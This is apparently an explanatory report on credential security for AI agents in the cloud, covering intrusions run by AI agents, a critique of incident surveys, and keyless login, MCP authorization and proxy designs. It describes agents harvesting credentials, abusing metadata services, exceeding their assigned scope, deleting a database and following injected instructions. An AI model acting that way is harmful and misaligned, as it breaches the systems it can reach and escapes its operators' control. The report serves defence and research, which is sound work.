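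The whole attack took 72 hours. Sygnia's investigators estimate from experience that it would have taken weeks without AI. Even if a company had noticed quickly, disabling the first key would not have been enough, because the attacker had created new users and keys that would still have worked.

The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an even faster theft. A criminal broke into an organization's cloud account in the second quarter of 2026 and built a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. In less than six hours, the agents collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organizations. CyberInsider reports that they handled errors as they arose and didn't need constant human direction. Their requests came from the hacked organization's network addresses, so they looked to the other organizations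 like traffic from a legitimate company.

The published accounts don't cover what the thousands of credentials opened or how many worked. Google also found a separate server with a dashboard for sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including ones for cloud and AI services. This is much the same work that GitGuardian does, and it can make a large collection of old keys useful to a thief.

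Riley reports that Google had not yet seen "fully autonomous attack pipelines" in use against real targets. CyberInsider makes the narrower claim that Google had not seen attackers automate the whole process of finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The difference matters because a thief with a working key doesn't need an unknown flaw. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group had subtitled its next edition "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

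In December, the AI search company Perplexity described a more independent attacker, an agent that had spent about two weeks in late October and early November trying to break into its systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent used more than 40 disposable accounts and at one point sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It looked for credentials files in cloud storage and tried to use Perplexity's servers to get temporary credentials from Amazon's instance metadata service, the risk that AWS warns its customers about. Perplexity checked every address its servers were about to contact, and all these attempts failed.

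Perplexity then found the attacker's server, which had been left exposed. Its files showed that the agent had attacked two other companies and obtained cloud credentials there. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, also reports that it stole secrets from both. All three attacks were meant to get credentials for running two leading AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) reports that the agent never got that access.

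Perplexity has not named the other two companies, and neither has published its own account. Perplexity also credits its agent product with first noticing the attack, so its account also promotes that product. Still, the attacker's files are better evidence of what the agent did than the victims' logs alone would be.

Other attackers have targeted AI services. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google in which someone used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run them. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion in which AI agents took the master keys to the victim's cloud AI systems. In these cases the thief can profit from a key even if the account holds no valuable data, because the victim pays for the computing.

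AI agents that aren't working for criminals have also broken into systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models used publicly exposed credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached several credentials belonging to its services, according to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

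The table gives the main attacks for which investigators have published a duration.

| Attack | Part played by AI | Credentials used or sought | Time | What the attackers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | The stolen tokens belonged to an AI chat agent's connections | OAuth tokens for Salesforce | At least ten days of use | Salesforce data at potentially more than 700 organizations, and further keys in it |
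| Sysdig's case, November 2025; TechNadu | Assisted the attacker | Amazon keys in a public storage bucket | Eight minutes to full control | One Amazon account, through 19 identities |
| Google's case, second quarter of 2026; Riley | Agents collected the credentials | Credentials of other organizations | Under six hours | Thousands of credentials; their use is not public |
| Sygnia's case, published July 2026; Muncaster | Agents or AI tools worked on several tasks at once | An Amazon access key | 72 hours | Stored secrets, databases and control of running services |
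| Perplexity, October and November 2026; The Hacker News | An agent ran the attack | Amazon credentials that could run AI models | About two weeks | Nothing at Perplexity; cloud credentials at two other companies |

The times in the table are all far shorter than the 90-day rotation period in the SANS survey, although the Drift intruder had first entered Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier. Replacing keys every 90 days makes old leaks much less useful, including those that GitGuardian found still working after three years or more. But the attacker in Sygnia's case needed only three days, so a key stolen on the first day of a 90-day period would have worked for the whole attack.

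## Do companies that rely on static credentials have more AI incidents?

Known thefts show that attackers use static credentials, but they don't show whether companies with many of these credentials have more AI incidents than companies with few. The most quoted evidence that they do is *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) from Teleport, which sells a system that replaces stored credentials with cryptographic identities. Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 security leaders by telephone for the survey in December 2025. All worked at organizations with at least 500 employees, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that they were in the United States.

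Of the organizations, 67% reported high use of static credentials. In that group, 67% had had or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 47% of the organizations with low use. Teleport found a much wider gap for permissions. The rate was 76% where AI systems had more access than they needed ("over-privileged") and 17% where they had only the access they needed (least privilege).

### Could chance explain the gap?

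If 67% of the 205 organizations had high use, the two groups contained about 137 and 68 organizations. The margin of error for a difference between two groups combines the uncertainty in both:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)*

*1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 137 + 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 68) ≈ 0.14*

The gap is therefore 20 percentage points, with a margin of error that puts it between roughly 6 and 34. Chance alone probably didn't produce it, but the true gap could be small. About 32 of the 68 organizations with low use of static credentials reported an incident. If five more had done so, the range would have included zero.

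The 59-point gap for permissions is far too large to be due to chance. With groups of about 144 and 61, the range is roughly 47 to 71 points.

### What Teleport counted

Only 35% of the organizations had confirmed an incident. Another 24% suspected one but couldn't prove it, so about two in five of the "incidents" are suspicions. Teleport (2026) says in a press release that this second group "strongly suspect" an incident, but the wording in the survey report is only "suspected but unproven".

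Static credentials may make companies more likely to suspect AI incidents, because a company whose agents share a key may be unable to rule out the agents as the cause when something goes wrong. Confirmed incidents could be equally common in both groups and still fit the published figures. For example, if 35% of each group had a confirmed incident, and another 32% of the high-use group and 12% of the low-use group suspected one, the totals would be 67% and 47%. The overall rates of confirmed and suspected incidents would also be close to those Teleport reports. Teleport could test this by publishing the rate of confirmed incidents for each group.

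It's also unclear whether the static credentials were used for AI systems. The survey report describes high use of passwords, API keys and long-lived tokens in general, and doesn't define "high", but the press release says that 67% of organizations "still rely on static credentials for AI systems". A company that uses fixed keys for its backups and payroll, but roles for its agents, would fit the report's description but not the press release's. Its keys could contribute to an AI incident only if an agent or an attacker found one, as the agent did at PocketOS.

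Teleport also changes its wording on permissions. It asked how the access of AI systems compares with what a person doing the same job would get, and 70% answered that the AI systems have more (51% slightly and 19% significantly). But when it compares incident rates, it describes the over-privileged group as having "more access than needed". An agent that checks every customer's invoices may need more access than a clerk who handles one region, and an agent with exactly the clerk's access may have more than it needs. Teleport appears to have relabelled the answers to the first question. For incident rates of 76% and 17% to average 59%, about 71% of organizations must be in the over-privileged group, which is close to the 70% who answered "more than a human".

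Teleport then presents static credentials as the cause of the excess permissions, but its only evidence is the same 67% and 47% incident rates. It would need to show that AI systems have excess permissions more often at companies with many static credentials. If static credentials led to incidents only through excess permissions, AI systems would have to have excess permissions at about 85% of companies in the high-use group and 51% in the low-use group. In that case, companies should cut permissions, and replacing a broad static key with an equally broad short-lived credential would achieve little.

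### How much the definition of an incident matters

Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance differ by almost as much as Teleport's two groups. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which Token Security paid for, found that 65% of organizations reported at least one AI agent incident in the past year. In the survey behind Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), the figure was 47%. Both sponsors sell security products for agents and helped write the questions. Each survey had more than 400 responses, so chance alone would rarely produce an 18-point gap.

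Zenity's 47% covers security incidents involving an AI agent. The survey had a separate question about "scope violations", in which an agent goes beyond its task or authority. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest suppliers but emails one for a quote. In that survey, 53% of organizations said their agents occasionally or sometimes exceed their permissions, and 8% said they never do.

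Token's survey seems to have defined incidents more broadly than Zenity's. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) includes in the 65% incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", and an automated workflow need not contain a language model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* also lists consequences beyond security, such as unintended actions in business processes (41%) and delays to services (31%). The purchasing agent's email could therefore count as an incident in Token's survey but only as a scope violation in Zenity's. Growing use of agents may also explain part of the gap, since Zenity's survey took place in September and November 2025 and Token's in January 2026.

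The most serious consequence in Token's survey was data exposure, at 61%. If that is 61% of the organizations that had an incident, about 40% of all the organizations surveyed had data exposed, which is closer to Zenity's 47%.

A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. IBM (2026) reports that roughly one in five organizations in its yearly data breach study had an attack on AI models or applications. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* notes that all 602 organizations in the study had suffered a breach, so the share among companies in general is probably lower.

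| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share of organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Incidents involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |
| Teleport | 205 security leaders | AI-related incidents, confirmed or suspected | 59% |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incidents involving an AI agent | 47% |
| IBM | 602 organizations that had suffered a data breach | Attacks on AI models or applications | About 20% |

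IBM adds that 92% of the organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM gives no figure for organizations whose AI was not attacked, so this doesn't show whether missing controls lead to breaches. If 92% of the unattacked organizations also lacked the controls, there would be no link. Teleport's survey is better in this respect because it at least compares two groups. The Alliance's summaries of its two surveys don't compare incident rates by type of credential.

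### Companies that use more AI

A company with hundreds of agents probably has more static credentials than a company with three, and more chances for something to go wrong. This alone could produce Teleport's result. Suppose 80% of heavy AI users and 30% of light users have an incident whatever credentials they use, so that replacing static credentials would prevent no incidents. If heavy users make up 74% of the companies with many static credentials and 34% of those with few, the incident rates would still be 67% and 47%, as Teleport found.

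Teleport gives this kind of explanation for the differences it found between industries. Incident rates ranged from 84% in financial services to 36% in media and entertainment, and Teleport writes that the industries with high rates are probably further along in adopting AI rather than less secure. It doesn't consider whether the same is true of companies with many static credentials.

The survey also found that 72% of organizations confident in their AI deployment had an incident, compared with 33% of the rest. This 39-point gap is nearly twice the gap for static credentials. It probably exists because companies that use AI heavily become more confident and also have more incidents, not because confidence itself causes incidents.

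Incidents can also change how managers answer. A manager whose agent has just deleted a database is likely to conclude that it had too much access, while a manager with identical settings and no incident may think the access is about right. This could explain part of the gap between 76% and 17%. Incidents could also make static credentials look safer than they are, because a company that replaces its keys after a theft would report an incident and low use of static credentials.

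A company's general carefulness may also matter. Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026), based on a survey for Miggo Security, which sells protection for running applications, found another 20-point gap. Among organizations that took four to seven days to fix serious software flaws, 97% had an incident involving a known flaw, compared with 77% of those that took a day or less. Slow repairs very probably cause some of these incidents. But a company that fixes flaws within a day is probably also quick to delete old keys and remove permissions, so a survey about any one of these habits may partly measure the others.

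### Why some of the link is probably causal

Static credentials lead to some break-ins. Google Cloud describes an intruder who entered a company's systems in late 2025 with Amazon access keys. Investigators suspect that the keys first leaked in 2022, when someone broke into a password management provider. Credentials that expired within hours would have been useless by 2025. Datadog calls long-lived credentials one of the most common root causes of publicly documented cloud breaches, although companies are more likely to disclose some kinds of breach than others.

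Credential expiry is more valuable when detection is slow. In Zenity's survey, 58% of organizations needed at least five hours to detect and respond to an agent incident. A stolen one-hour credential would have expired by then, although the thief might still be able to obtain new ones.

Credential expiry does little to prevent an agent's own mistakes, which may make up a large share of the incidents Teleport's respondents reported. When Teleport asked about the risks of AI, 59% named AI that confidently applies a wrong configuration, and 54% named leaked secrets. If static credentials cause incidents, companies that use them heavily should have many more credential thefts but only slightly more bad configurations. Heavier use of AI would be the more likely explanation if both rose equally. Teleport's results don't separate the two kinds of incident.

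Static credentials therefore cause some incidents, but the 20 points don't measure the share of incidents that companies would avoid by replacing those credentials. That share could be close to zero or well above 20 points.

### How break-ins to cloud systems begin

Investigators' records avoid some of the problems with surveys, because someone has examined each incident. According to Google Cloud, attackers in the second half of 2025 got into systems on its cloud through flaws in outside software in 44.5% of incidents, and through "weak or absent credentials" in 27.2%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds* confirms that Google Cloud's report appeared in March and covers the previous six months, although the report's title includes "H1 2026" and Datadog dates the 44.5% to the first half of 2026.

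In the first half of 2025, credentials accounted for 47.1% of incidents and software flaws for only 2.9%. Google suggests that its safer default settings and better protection of credentials may have made the easier ways in harder to use. If so, that is some evidence that better credentials prevent break-ins, though Google is judging its own product. Google doesn't state how many incidents it counted, but as few as 34 in the first half of the year and 81 in the second would give these percentages. If the totals were that small, chance could almost explain the fall in the share for credentials, though not the rise in the share for software flaws.

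The 27.2% doesn't measure static credentials either. A weak credential is one that an attacker can guess, such as a simple password. A long random API key is static, but it is neither weak nor absent, even if an attacker has stolen a copy.

The same report includes very different figures from Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins. Attackers first got in through identity problems in 83% of Mandiant's cases and through software flaws in 2%. The earlier figures cover attacks on Google's cloud, including automated ones by criminals who want free computing power. Mandiant's cases can involve any cloud provider, as well as online services such as Salesforce, which thieves usually enter with somebody's login.

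Most of the 83% isn't clearly about static credentials. Tricking people by phone, email or other means accounts for 31% of all cases, and dishonest insiders for 7%. Stolen credentials belonging to people or programs account for 21%, and access through outside suppliers, as in the Drift thefts, for another 21%. Infected software accounts for the remaining 3%. Mandiant doesn't separate fixed keys from other credentials. It also counts some stolen credentials under misconfiguration (7% of cases) because the attackers found them in badly protected code repositories.

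The telecommunications company Verizon also found software flaws ahead of stolen credentials in its latest yearly study, which covers all kinds of systems. This is the first time in the study's 19 years that stolen credentials have not ranked first, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Security Point Break (2026) puts software flaws at 31% and credential abuse at 13%, and attributes part of the fall in credential abuse to a change of method.

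These shares count only the first step of a break-in. Passwork, a vendor whose blog summarizes the study, reports that credential abuse occurs at some point in 39% of the breaches, three times the share that start with it. A count of first steps would list Sygnia's case under software flaws, because the attack began with a flawed application, even though an Amazon access key opened the account. Static keys can therefore still contribute to breaches even as the share that start with software flaws rises.

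### What kind of study could settle it?

A better study would measure credentials before the incidents happen and wouldn't rely on managers' answers. Researchers could search logs, as Datadog did, to count the static keys each company's agents use, then follow the companies for a year. Investigators who don't know which companies have many keys would decide what counts as an incident, and would record thefts and agents' mistakes separately. The researchers would then compare companies that are in the same industry and have similar sizes and numbers of agents.

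Such a study would need to be much larger than Teleport's, because confirmed thefts are rarer than suspected incidents. Suppose thieves misuse an agent's credential each year at 4% of companies with few static keys and 6% of companies with many. Researchers would need nearly 1,900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Datadog's sample of thousands of organizations might be large enough.

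Even then, careful companies might differ from careless ones in ways that nobody recorded. A randomized experiment would avoid this problem. A company that plans to move 400 agents to short-lived credentials could randomly pick 200 to move first, leave their permissions unchanged, and compare the two groups for six months. One company would see too few thefts to learn much, so many would have to pool their results.

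A cloud provider could produce similar evidence by changing a default. If Microsoft stopped activating static keys on new Foundry resources, researchers could compare resources created in the weeks before and after the change. The customers in the two groups would probably be similar, so a difference in thefts would most likely come from the keys.

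## How can an agent log in without a stored secret, and why do many companies not do this?

An agent can log in without a stored secret if a platform that the cloud already trusts confirms which program is running. On a provider's own virtual machines this takes little work, because the provider runs both the machine and the storage service. An agent in a deployment pipeline or on another company's cloud has to carry that confirmation from one company to another, usually through keyless authentication.

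### Keyless authentication step by step

Suppose a retailer called Larkfield has an agent that reads a sales file every night and writes a report on it. The agent runs in a pipeline service, and the file is in Larkfield's account with a separate cloud provider. In a one-time setup, an administrator registers the pipeline service as an issuer, meaning a party whose signed statements the cloud account accepts. The administrator also creates a role that can read only the storage bucket that holds the file. The role's trust policy lists the conditions a statement must meet before a program can use the role.

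Each night's login then takes five steps:

1. The pipeline service fetches the agent's code and starts the run, so it has a record of which project and which branch (a separate line of versions) the code came from.
2. Software in the run asks the pipeline service for a statement of these facts, and the service signs one.
3. The software sends the statement to the cloud's login service and names the role it wants.
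4. The login service checks the signature, the expiry time and the conditions in the trust policy.
5. If everything is in order, the login service returns temporary credentials for the role, often valid for an hour, and the agent reads the file with them.

The statement is usually a JSON Web Token, a short text in a standard format with a signature attached. Larkfield's might contain these fields:

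| Field | Example | What it tells the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The pipeline service's address | Who signed the statement |
| sub (subject) | larkfield/sales-agent, branch main | Which code is running |
| aud (audience) | The cloud's login service | Who may accept the statement |
| iat (issued at) | 02:00:00 | When the run asked for it |
| exp (expires) | 02:05:00 | When to start refusing it |
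| jti (token ID) | 7f3a91 | Which statement this is, so that the cloud can refuse a repeat |

The pipeline service signs the statement with a private key that it never shares, and it publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Larkfield therefore has no stored secret that a thief could copy between runs. During a run, a thief could copy the statement and exchange it within five minutes, or copy the temporary credentials and use them until they expire.

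The audience field stops a service that receives one of these statements from reusing it. Without that field, an outside service that the agent had logged in to could send the statement to Larkfield's cloud account and log in there as the agent.

An agent on one provider's cloud can log in to another provider's in the same way. The first provider's metadata service supplies the signed statement, and the second provider checks it.

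### Conditions that let in the wrong programs

A valid signature shows only that the pipeline service issued the statement, and a large service issues such statements to all its customers. Whether the role is safe depends on how strictly the trust policy checks the subject.

| Condition on the subject | Who can use the role |
|---|---|
| None | Any customer of the pipeline service |
| Begins with "larkfield" | Every Larkfield project, and any outsider who registers a name such as "larkfield-demo" |
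| Any branch of larkfield/sales-agent | Anyone who can add a branch to that project |
| Branch main of larkfield/sales-agent | Only runs of the code on the main branch |

If the role's trust policy had no condition, an outsider could open a free account with the pipeline service, start a run and read Larkfield's sales file without stealing a credential. AWS now requires trust policies for GitHub's pipelines to check the subject, but it enforces this only when an administrator creates or changes a role, so older roles may still lack the condition.

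Allowing any branch is an easy mistake because developers want to test changes before merging them. The mistake is riskier when coding agents work on the project. An agent that can add a branch could also add pipeline instructions there, and the run would get the production role before anyone had reviewed the code. A company can avoid this by giving test branches a separate role that can access only test data.

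### SPIFFE and SPIRE

A company with programs on two clouds and in its own data centre can use SPIFFE, the open standard for workload identities, instead of a different login arrangement for each. SPIFFE gives all the programs the same kind of identity document, and SPIRE is software that issues these documents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists SPIFFE and SPIRE together as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

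SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on each machine. SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it contains no AI. The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document the cloud provider has signed for that machine. It can then obtain identities for the programs running there.

A program that needs an identity contacts the helper without a password or key. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process and collects facts about it, such as the user account it runs under, the location of its program file or the container image it started from. If these match an entry an administrator has registered, the program receives a short-lived certificate or signed token containing its name.

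The program's settings contain no credential for a thief to copy. To get the identity, the thief would have to run a program on the same machine and have it pass the helper's checks. As with a trust policy, an administrator can make those checks too loose. If the entry names only a user account, every program running under that account can get the identity, including a script the agent has just written.

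Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production use but note that it covers identity and not authorization. The receiving service also has to accept the identity document, and some services do so directly. For others, SPIRE can issue a token, as the pipeline service does in Larkfield's case, and the program exchanges it for a cloud role.

### Acting for a named person

So far the agent has logged in as itself. But if Maria, a sales manager at Larkfield, asks it for a report on the northern region, the storage service should also be able to check Maria's rights. OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, allows this without giving the agent Maria's password.

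The agent's software sends the authorization server two tokens, one that represents Maria and one that represents the agent, along with the scope it wants. The server replies with a third token for use at the storage service. Its subject field names Maria and its "act" field, short for actor, names the agent. It might allow reading the northern sales files for ten minutes, even though Maria can read and edit the files of every region. A sensible rule for the new token is:

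*new token's scope = what Maria may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the software asked for*

The standard lets the company choose this rule but doesn't require it. It also lets a server omit the actor field, in which case the agent impersonates Maria. The last term in the formula is weak too, because the server can check what the software requested but not what the report needs. If the software always requests every permission, the token will grant all the permissions that Maria and the agent share.

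Agents sometimes pass part of a job to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues say that each handoff should narrow the permitted actions, but they found that OAuth handles only the first handoff well.

### What MCP's rules require

MCP had no authentication when it first appeared, South reports. The current rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 28, 2026 edition, build on OAuth. If an agent's software contacts a protected MCP server without a token, the server rejects the request and returns the location of its authorization server and, ideally, the scope the request needs. The software then opens a browser page where the person logs in and approves the access. It receives an access token, which it must attach to every later request. If the agent at first needed only to read files and now has to write one, the MCP server rejects the request and returns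 the extra scope required, and the software can ask for approval of that scope.

The software must specify which MCP server a token is for, and the server must refuse tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service on the agent's behalf to get a separate token for that service, and forbids it to pass along the one it received. Otherwise, a token for a calendar tool could be used to open the company's files. The software must also use PKCE, which protects against intercepted login codes, but short-lived access tokens are only a recommendation.

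*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice. One applies to agents that use many authorization servers, any of which an attacker might run. When a login reply names the server that sent it, the agent's software must now check that this is the server it contacted. This prevents an attacker's server from collecting a code meant for a legitimate one.

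The rules allow static keys in two ways. Authorization is optional, so a developer can publish an MCP server without it. Under the rules, programs also should not use this procedure for an MCP server that communicates with the agent directly on the same machine. Such a server should instead take its credentials from its "environment", which often means a fixed key in a settings file. This may be one reason OAuth was so rare in the analysis of open-source MCP servers.

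Even a server that follows every rule may hold a static key of its own. After the agent logs in to the MCP server, the server has to log in to the tool it connects to, such as Salesforce or GitHub. South reports that MCP had not fully standardized this second login and that developers often built their own solutions. The 2026 rules allow the server to use OAuth for it, but this works only if the tool supports OAuth.

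Companies also complained that every employee had to approve every MCP server separately. An extension to MCP moves that decision to the company's identity provider, the central system through which employees log in. The extension became stable on June 18, 2026, according to MCP.Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026). It uses token exchange. The employee logs in once, and the agent's software exchanges proof of that login for a signed grant from the identity provider. The software vendor Archestra lists the grant's contents as the user, the program acting for the user, the authorization server that should receive the grant, the MCP server and the permitted scopes.

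The software sends this grant to the MCP server's authorization server, which checks it much as a cloud checks a pipeline's statement. Under Anthropic's instructions for services that connect to Claude, the authorization server confirms that the issuer is the one registered for that customer, verifies the signature, and then checks the audience, the program's name, the expiry time and the token ID. It returns an access token only if all these checks pass.

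The Model Context Protocol announcement lists Okta as the first identity provider to support the extension. Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code support it on the agent's side, and seven services, including Atlassian, Figma and Supabase, had added it to their MCP servers by the time of the announcement. Employees get access according to the groups and roles they already have. This saves a lot of clicking, but the agent's access then depends more on the employee's job than on the task, so an agent working for someone in twenty groups may have access to a great deal.

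### When a system accepts only a fixed key

None of these methods works if the receiving system accepts only a password or an API key. The company then has to store a secret somewhere, but it can keep the secret away from the agent.

A vault is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form and gives them out to programs that prove their identity. A program can do this with a workload identity, so it doesn't need a stored password to access the vault. Otsuka and colleagues note that HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used product, has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21. A vault can also provide short-lived logins for some old systems. If a database accepts only passwords, for example, the vault can create a new database user with a random password when the agent starts a job and delete that user an hour later.

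A vault on its own still gives the key to the program that asks for it. If that program is the agent, the key may end up in the text the model reads, in a log or in a file the agent writes. A proxy between the agent and the service avoids this because the agent never has the key. The agent sends its request to the proxy. The proxy checks which agent is calling and whether it may make this request, then adds the key from the vault, forwards the request and returns the answer. For an Amazon access key, the proxy has to use the secret to calculate the request's signature, since the secret itself is never part of the request.

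Bu (2026), writing to the mailing list of an internet standards group, argues for separating the component that uses credentials from the component that plans. If prompt injection misleads the planner, the other component can still enforce a narrower policy, even when the provider's key allows far more. At PocketOS, for instance, a proxy that forwarded only requests to add or remove domains would have refused the deletion, provided the agent had no other copy of the token.

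That last condition is hard to meet, because a proxy protects only the keys a company has moved behind it. A proxy also concentrates risk, because one that holds keys for fifty services is worth attacking. The criminals who planted code in LiteLLM seem to have realized this. Someone also has to write rules for which requests the proxy forwards, and for a large API this can take longer than connecting the agent.

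### Why companies keep static keys

Copying an API key into a settings file takes a few minutes. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, says that giving an agent a long-lived key or token is often the quickest way to get a first version running. If that version proves useful, people start to depend on it and leave the key in place.

Baron's survey for Aembit asked how much engineering time a company needs to implement and maintain authentication or credential handling for a typical agent. Of the respondents, 17% said less than one day, 23% one to three days, 20% four to ten days and 7% more than ten days. Another 32% did not know. About 60% of those who gave an estimate said three days or less.

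The question covers all credential handling, so these answers don't show that keyless login takes longer than using static keys. Some of the time may be spent storing and replacing static keys, which keyless login makes unnecessary. Aembit also sells a product that automates this work. Still, if one agent takes four to ten days, 50 agents would take 200 to 500 days, and a manager could reasonably put other work first.

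The actual work of setting up keyless login probably grows more slowly than that. A company registers a pipeline service as an issuer only once, and each further agent needs only a role and a trust policy. The first team to make the change therefore does most of the work, and later teams benefit. Companies that let each team choose its own method will likely never make the change, because copying a key is less work for any one team.

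The cloud records and GitGuardian's retests suggested that fear of an outage also keeps old keys in use. An administrator can reduce the risk by making the change in stages, first giving the program its new login while the old key still works. The administrator can then check the cloud's record of when the key was last used to see whether anything else depends on it. On Amazon's cloud, the administrator can also deactivate the key for a few weeks before deleting it, and reactivate it if something fails. A program that runs once a year could still fail ten months later, when staff may no longer remember the change.

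Some systems can't accept keyless login until their makers add it. If a supplier's ordering service offers only API keys, the company has to use one, and replacing an accounting system to get rid of one password is rarely worth the cost. A vault or proxy helps in these cases, but it's another system to buy and run.

A cloud or pipeline service can confirm which software it started, but no such service can do this for an agent that a developer starts on a laptop. NIST says local agents make it hard to keep a central register and encourage people to store static credentials in local files. It suggests running these agents in a tightly controlled container, which limits what they can reach but doesn't by itself give them an identity that a cloud would accept.

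A company may also have nobody in charge of switching to keyless login. When Baron asked who is mainly responsible for how agents authenticate and access systems, 28% named security, 21% development or engineering and 19% IT. Only 9% named the identity team, and another 9% said there was no clear owner. The low figure for identity teams may be less worrying than it looks, because many companies have no such team or count it as part of security. But keyless login does need more than one group. At Larkfield, developers control the pipeline and an administrator controls the cloud account, so neither can set it up alone, while a developer who already has a working key can use it without asking anyone.

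Managers may also care more about monitoring agents than about how agents log in. Baron asked which capabilities would most help companies use more agents safely, and 52% of respondents chose seeing in real time what agents do. Short-lived access for each task was chosen by 32%, and standard ways for agents to authenticate by 30%.

### Defaults, and controls that block new keys

Cloud providers advise against static keys but make them easy to get. AWS recommends roles, Google recommends attaching service accounts to machines, and Microsoft recommends managed identities. Yet all three offer static keys as a quick start for their AI services, and the setup guides for popular MCP servers do much the same. A developer who follows the instructions may end up with a static key without having chosen one.

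Administrators can block the creation or use of stored secrets. On Amazon's cloud, they can block new access keys with a service control policy, a rule covering many accounts at once. Google has a similar rule against new service account keys, which is on by default for organizations created since May 2024. On Microsoft's cloud, administrators can turn off login by key for AI resources and stop developers from adding new passwords to app registrations.

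These controls have gaps. The AWS and Google rules leave existing keys working, including the oldest, whereas turning off key login on a Microsoft AI resource disables its existing keys. AWS also treats creating a long-lived Bedrock key as a separate action from creating an access key, so an administrator who blocks only access keys will still allow new Bedrock keys.

A company would do better to offer a tested template for keyless login before it blocks new keys. Otherwise, a developer with a deadline may copy a key that another program already uses. The number of keys would stay the same, and it would be harder to tell from the logs which program used a key. When the company does block new keys, it can make exceptions for systems that accept nothing else. Each exception can have an owner and an end date, which gives the company a list of the static keys it still has to deal with.

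### NIST and the internet standards groups

Much of the technology is ready, but there is no finished standard for how to combine it for agents. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems with companies, is responsible for this work. In the center's February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project on agent identity that would produce a practice guide, with worked examples built from products already on sale. The project would cover agents inside companies but not agents from untrusted outsiders.

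That paper consists mostly of questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November talk, Galluzzo (2026) says that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. According to the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence; the paper uses "AI"), a summary of the comments is out. The draft project description is still to come, so companies can't expect the practice guide soon.

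NIST says that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them, and that SPIFFE and OAuth are a sound base. It also recommends an OAuth addition called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a private key that the program holds. The program has to sign each request with that key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

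The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and most other internet standards, is working on the same question. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, treats agents as a kind of workload and shows how to apply existing standards to them without defining new ones. Its six authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three security companies. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft, which means the group has agreed to develop it, but adoption does not imply approval of the contents.

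An early IETF draft can't mandate anything, although SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* says that the first version of the agent draft, from March 2026, calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and "mandates" certificates or similar credentials. The July version by Kasselman and colleagues has the intended status "informational", which the IETF uses for documents that give advice and set no requirements. Even when the group finishes the document, companies will be free to ignore it unless customers, auditors or regulators ask them to follow it.

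## What do short-lived credentials leave unsolved?

Suppose Larkfield's sales agent now uses one-hour tokens instead of a stored key, and its software fetches a new token before the old one expires. A thief can't use an expired token. But if the agent misreads a request or follows instructions hidden in a document, it acts with a valid token, and its software keeps fetching new ones until someone notices.

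### Fourteen hours with a one-hour token

Akeyless puts the average time to detect a compromised agent at 14 hours. In that time, the agent's software would fetch 14 one-hour tokens, replacing each as it expired, so the misuse would continue uninterrupted. Switching to 30-minute tokens would not shorten the misuse, because the software would fetch 28 of them instead.

| Who misuses the credential | With a fixed key | With a one-hour token that renews automatically |
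|---|---|---|
| A thief who copies the credential and leaves | 14 hours | At most 1 hour |
| A thief who can also renew it, for example with malware that stays on the machine | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| The company's own agent, misled or mistaken | 14 hours | 14 hours |

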